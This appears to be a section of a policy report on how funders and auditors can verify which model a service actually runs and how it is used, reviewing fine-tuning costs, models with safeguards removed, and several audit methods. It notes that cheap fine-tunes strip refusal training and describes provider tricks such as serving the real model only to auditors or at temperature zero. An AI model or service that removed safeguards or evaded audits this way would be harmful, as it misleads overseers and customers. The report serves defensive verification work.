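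*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo et al., 2026) divides a served model into five layers: the model itself, the software that runs it, the interface that customers connect to, the instructions and documents supplied with each question, and what people do with the answers. A training record covers only part of the first layer. The developer may not control the other four, because a second company may serve the model, a third may build an application on it, and a reseller may stand between them and the customer.

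### Another 42 hours of training

Suppose somebody trains the finished 8-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens, which is 1% of the original run. That takes $4.8 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. On one server with eight H100s, at the same 40% efficiency as before, the time needed is

$$\frac{4.8 \times 10^{20}}{8 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4} \approx 152{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 42 \text{ hours}.$$

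The public cluster's scheduler would have recorded these 337 GPU-hours, but no public log covers them if they are run on a rented server. At $3 per GPU-hour, renting them would cost about $1,000.

Many fine-tunes are much smaller than this. Ten thousand conversations of 1,000 tokens each come to 10 million tokens, and the same server could train on them in about two and a half minutes. Even a small fine-tune can undo what the original developer taught the model about refusing harmful requests. Qi and colleagues reported in a 2024 paper that fine-tuning compromises safety even when users do not intend it to.

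### Removed safeguards

Some people remove safeguards on purpose. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and March 2026 and found 3,471 whose safeguards somebody had deliberately stripped out. It also found 8,164 compressed copies of such models. Producers published about 89 a month until a tool that automates the work appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Models of 3 to 8 billion parameters made up 41% of everything it found, so the example model would be a typical target. (These are counts of repositories, which a language model sorted into categories, so they are approximate.)

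Modifying a trained model can greatly change its behaviour. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned a modified version of a 24-billion-parameter model made by the French company Mistral. Venice says the modified version refuses only 2.2% of requests. A complete training record for Mistral's original would not have shown this change.

The developer can't undo such changes by withdrawing the original. 10a Labs points out that copies stay online in other accounts and file formats.

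Most people who modify a model probably have harmless reasons. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted 2,688 derivatives of a few popular base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters in January 2026, and people make such versions for many tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, but it describes highly motivated users as a concern. The training record contains no information about either group.

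### The same weights can behave differently

A company can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, for example by editing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that companies usually put before every user's message. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) mention three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Grok's owner blamed rogue employees for two incidents and a bad update for the third.

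A smaller accident shows how much such settings can change an answer. While preparing the experiments for *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), Alimoğlu ran one question twice and got answers that scored 0.95 apart in meaning, when any distance above about 0.61 counted as a different answer in the later tests. The software had silently picked up settings from the computer it ran on, and Alimoğlu had to fix the prompt and discard the early answers.

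A language model by itself only produces text, but it can act once somebody connects it to a web browser or a payment system, and the training record does not show which tools it will get. How well it uses them also depends on who serves it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a rough comparison of tool calls, some companies serving the model Kimi K2 reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference version.

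A record of how a model was trained doesn't establish how it behaves, even if nobody changes the model after training. With a perfect record, a verifier can confirm that the declared steps produced the model's weights, but those steps can still produce a dangerous model. Nobody can currently determine from the weights alone how the model will answer every request. Someone has to run the model and test it, and the tests cover only the requests that the testers thought of.

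### What training data reveals about intended use

The best argument for relying on the record anyway is that developers choose data and objectives to suit a model's purpose, so both should indicate what that purpose is. This is often true of narrow models. A model trained only on chest X-rays, to detect pneumonia, can't write fraudulent emails. An unusual objective can be just as revealing. If a funder approved a homework tutor and the record shows that the developer rewarded the model for breaking into computers, the funder should ask why.

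Narrow data still leaves some uses open, since a model that predicts which molecules are poisonous can help a chemist avoid them or find them. The argument mostly fails for general models. A tutoring model and a propaganda model could start from the same trillion tokens of web text, and the fine-tuning that separates them might take two minutes on someone else's server. 10a Labs found 77 software projects that used Venice's service or its modified Mistral model. They included chatbots, coding assistants, cybersecurity tools and at least one clone of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals. Studying the model's training data would not have revealed that any of them was a WormGPT clone.

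Intended use describes only what the developer plans, and once the weights are public, most users are people the developer doesn't know. Harack and colleagues see the same problem in agreements under which one state gives another chips or other AI resources, which resemble grants of cluster time on a larger scale. They expect better verification to help these agreements only a little over the next few years, because the risk of later misuse will remain the main obstacle.

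### Checking which model answers

Claims about deployment need evidence from the deployment itself. Even the narrowest claim, that a company serves the model it says it serves, often looks doubtful. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited 24 endpoints (addresses where software can query a model) run by unofficial resellers of well-known models. Eleven failed a test of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. According to the paper, such tests support a suspicion that a reseller has substituted another model but don't prove it.

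If the verifier has the model's weights, the method of Karvonen and colleagues gives much more precise evidence. To choose each token, a model computes a score $\ell_i$ for every possible token $i$. The serving software then adds random noise and picks the token with the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

Here $T$ is the *temperature*, which sets how random the answers are, and $g_i$ is noise generated from a seed. A verifier with the weights, the settings and the seed can recompute all of this and find the token $\hat{t}$ that it would have picked itself. It then compares $\hat{t}$ with the token $t^*$ that the provider (the company serving the model) actually returned:

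$$\delta = z_{\hat{t}} - z_{t^*}$$

If the two tokens are the same, $\delta$ is zero. Honest providers and verifiers agreed on more than 98% of tokens, and rounding differences explained the rest. A provider that secretly runs a cheaper model produces larger gaps. 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model with weights compressed to 4 bits from the real one almost perfectly. Smaller deviations took thousands of tokens to detect, and a slightly raised temperature on one model was still hard to detect after 10,000. The experiments covered compressed models, wrong settings and simulated bugs, but not fine-tuned models. A fine-tune that noticeably changes the answers would probably also widen the gaps, but somebody should test this before a funder relies on it.

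To check outputs sampled above temperature zero, a verifier needs the provider to use a known sampling procedure and accept the verifier's seed. At temperature zero there is no sampling noise, so a verifier can check an openly available model without the provider's help. A dishonest provider could exploit this by serving the real model only for requests at temperature zero.

Karvonen and colleagues tried the temperature-zero check on five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, a model the same size as the running example. Two gave results consistent with what they advertised, and three differed more. Two of those three used an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. A verifier who finds a mismatch should ask about such settings before alleging fraud.

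A provider might also cheat on only a fraction of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for this using nothing but the returned text and a copy of the claimed model. The auditor runs the claimed model over each answer and computes how surprising the answer is compared with what that model typically writes:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

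For each token $t$, $s_t$ measures how surprising the token is under the model, $H_t$ is the expected value of $s_t$ at that position, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance. The auditor first adjusts for an unknown temperature, which shifts all the answers' scores together, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents in fees, the audit wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. When the provider swapped 10% of the answers, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

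At everyday settings, the audit never detected a provider that answered 10% of requests with the previous release of the same model, as served on its developer's own platform. When the provider did this for 25% of requests, the audit detected it 7% of the time. A lightly fine-tuned version of the recorded model could be even more similar to it than the previous release is, so passing this audit wouldn't rule out that a provider had used one.

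Chauvin and colleagues test only whether a service has changed since the last check. They send the single letter "x" every hour and compare the probabilities the service reports for the first token of its reply. At the prices they assumed, this costs 14 cents a year. The method can detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, though LoRA fine-tuning is harder to detect because it changes the weights much less. Over more than four months they monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models whose weights are public. Two providers said they couldn't share details, and two others didn't reply. The method works only if the service reports probabilities, which 23% of reachable endpoints did on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for such services. It also can't show whether a change came from new weights, a new system prompt or new hardware.

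### Proofs and attestation from the provider

A provider that wants to be believed can supply stronger evidence. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider commits to a short trace of the model's internal activity for each request and opens it if an auditor asks. An older scheme requested the trace only after the answer, so a provider could serve customers from a cheaper model and run the advertised one only for the auditor. Committing first added at most 2.1% overhead when the server handled 32 requests at once.

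*NanoZK* (2026) lets a provider prove in zero knowledge that an answer came from committed weights, without showing the auditor those weights. If the developer had filed the same commitment on the cluster, the proof would link the answer to the recorded run. Such proofs have been slow so far. Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier system that took 803 seconds per step on a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

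Attested inference is more practical. It works like the attested training described earlier, and the example model is small enough to run on one GPU. The hardware's signed statement should cover the system prompt as well as the weights and software. The customer's encrypted connection has to end inside the attested machine, because otherwise the provider could show that machine to the auditor and answer customers from another.

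Zhou and colleagues evaluated 50 defences and found that customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider without that provider's cooperation. None of the seven groups of standards and regulations they compared covers, from the customer's side, whether a service delivers the model it promised. A funder could fill this gap for its own projects by requiring attested inference in the offer letter, at least for models that the developer serves itself.

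Products that combine a model with searches and tools are harder to check. Alimoğlu had each stage commit to its inputs and outputs so that anyone could rerun it and check whether the results meant the same thing. With a fixed limit on how far the answers could differ, the check accepted 27 of 29 invented answers to the right question, even with five re-runs. With a limit set separately for each case, it rejected 19 of the 29. A re-run can show that an answer is plausible for that input, but not that the system produced it.

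### Who uses the model, and for what

If all these checks pass, the funder knows which model answered, but not who asked or why. A provider's usage log is the most direct evidence, since it can contain the account, the time, the question and the answer. The provider could protect the log against later changes with the same trees and witnesses as the cluster's job records. However, users' questions contain medical details and trade secrets, so an outside auditor will usually get only totals or a sample. Even the full text can leave the user's purpose unclear, since a charity and a fraudster might both ask for a persuasive letter to pensioners.

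A model that people download may have no usage log. The example model takes up 4 gigabytes when stored at 4 bits per weight and runs on an ordinary laptop. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications built on models without safeguards and classified a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. Of all these applications, 43% mention Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The public code shows what each application was built to do, but not how many people use it or whether it has harmed anyone.

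Incident reports can fill some of that gap by showing that something went wrong at least once, but only if somebody noticed and chose to report it. The public explanations for the Grok incidents, for example, came from the company itself. The absence of reports is weak evidence that a model is harmless, especially if it runs on private machines. Somebody also has to connect the incident to a particular model, which may require the tests of descent described earlier. The EU AI Act's duty to report serious incidents would not normally apply to the example model, because its training run used only about one two-hundredth of the threshold compute.

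| Evidence | What it can show | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed answers (Karvonen and colleagues) | The answers fit the reference weights and settings | A holder of the weights, and the provider unless the temperature is zero |
| Text-only audit (*API-TAIL*) | Some answers probably came from another model | A holder of the weights |
| Change tracking (Chauvin and colleagues) | Something has changed since the last check | A provider whose service reports probabilities |
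| Committed traces or zero-knowledge proofs | The checked answers came from the committed model | The provider |
| Attested inference | Which weights and software the server loaded | The provider and the chip's manufacturer |
| Usage logs | Which accounts used the model and what they asked | The provider |
| Incident reports | Something went wrong at least once | Whoever noticed it |

### A fixed reference

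Most checks on served models compare them with a reference, and the training record can help verify that reference. An auditor who replays answers needs a copy of the weights and has to know that it is the right one. If the provider supplies the copy, it could hand over the weights it is currently serving, even if they are the wrong ones. With the hash from the cluster's log, the auditor can confirm that the copy matches the weights the developer filed at the end of the run.

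The developer should also file a short statement when it starts serving the model, giving the hash of the weights, any compression, the system prompt, the sampling settings, and the address where customers reach the service. Without this statement, the developer can explain away any mismatch in the comparison as a legitimate change of settings.

An auditor can check which model a service runs even if the weights aren't public. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a check in which the auditor has no weights and compares the service with a trusted reference deployment, using a few hundred tokens of output. If the developer agrees, the operator could run that reference deployment inside the cluster from the filed checkpoint, and the auditor would send the same questions to both. Some providers might recognise the auditor's questions and use the real model only for those, so the auditor should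 vary them and send them from ordinary customer accounts.

A match also means that other evidence about the recorded weights can apply to the served model. If a safety institute has tested those weights for dangerous behaviour, the funder can apply the results to the service, as long as the service uses the same system prompt and tools as the test did. But Zhang and colleagues warn that an endpoint that passes one check may behave differently later, so the auditor has to keep checking for as long as anyone relies on the result.
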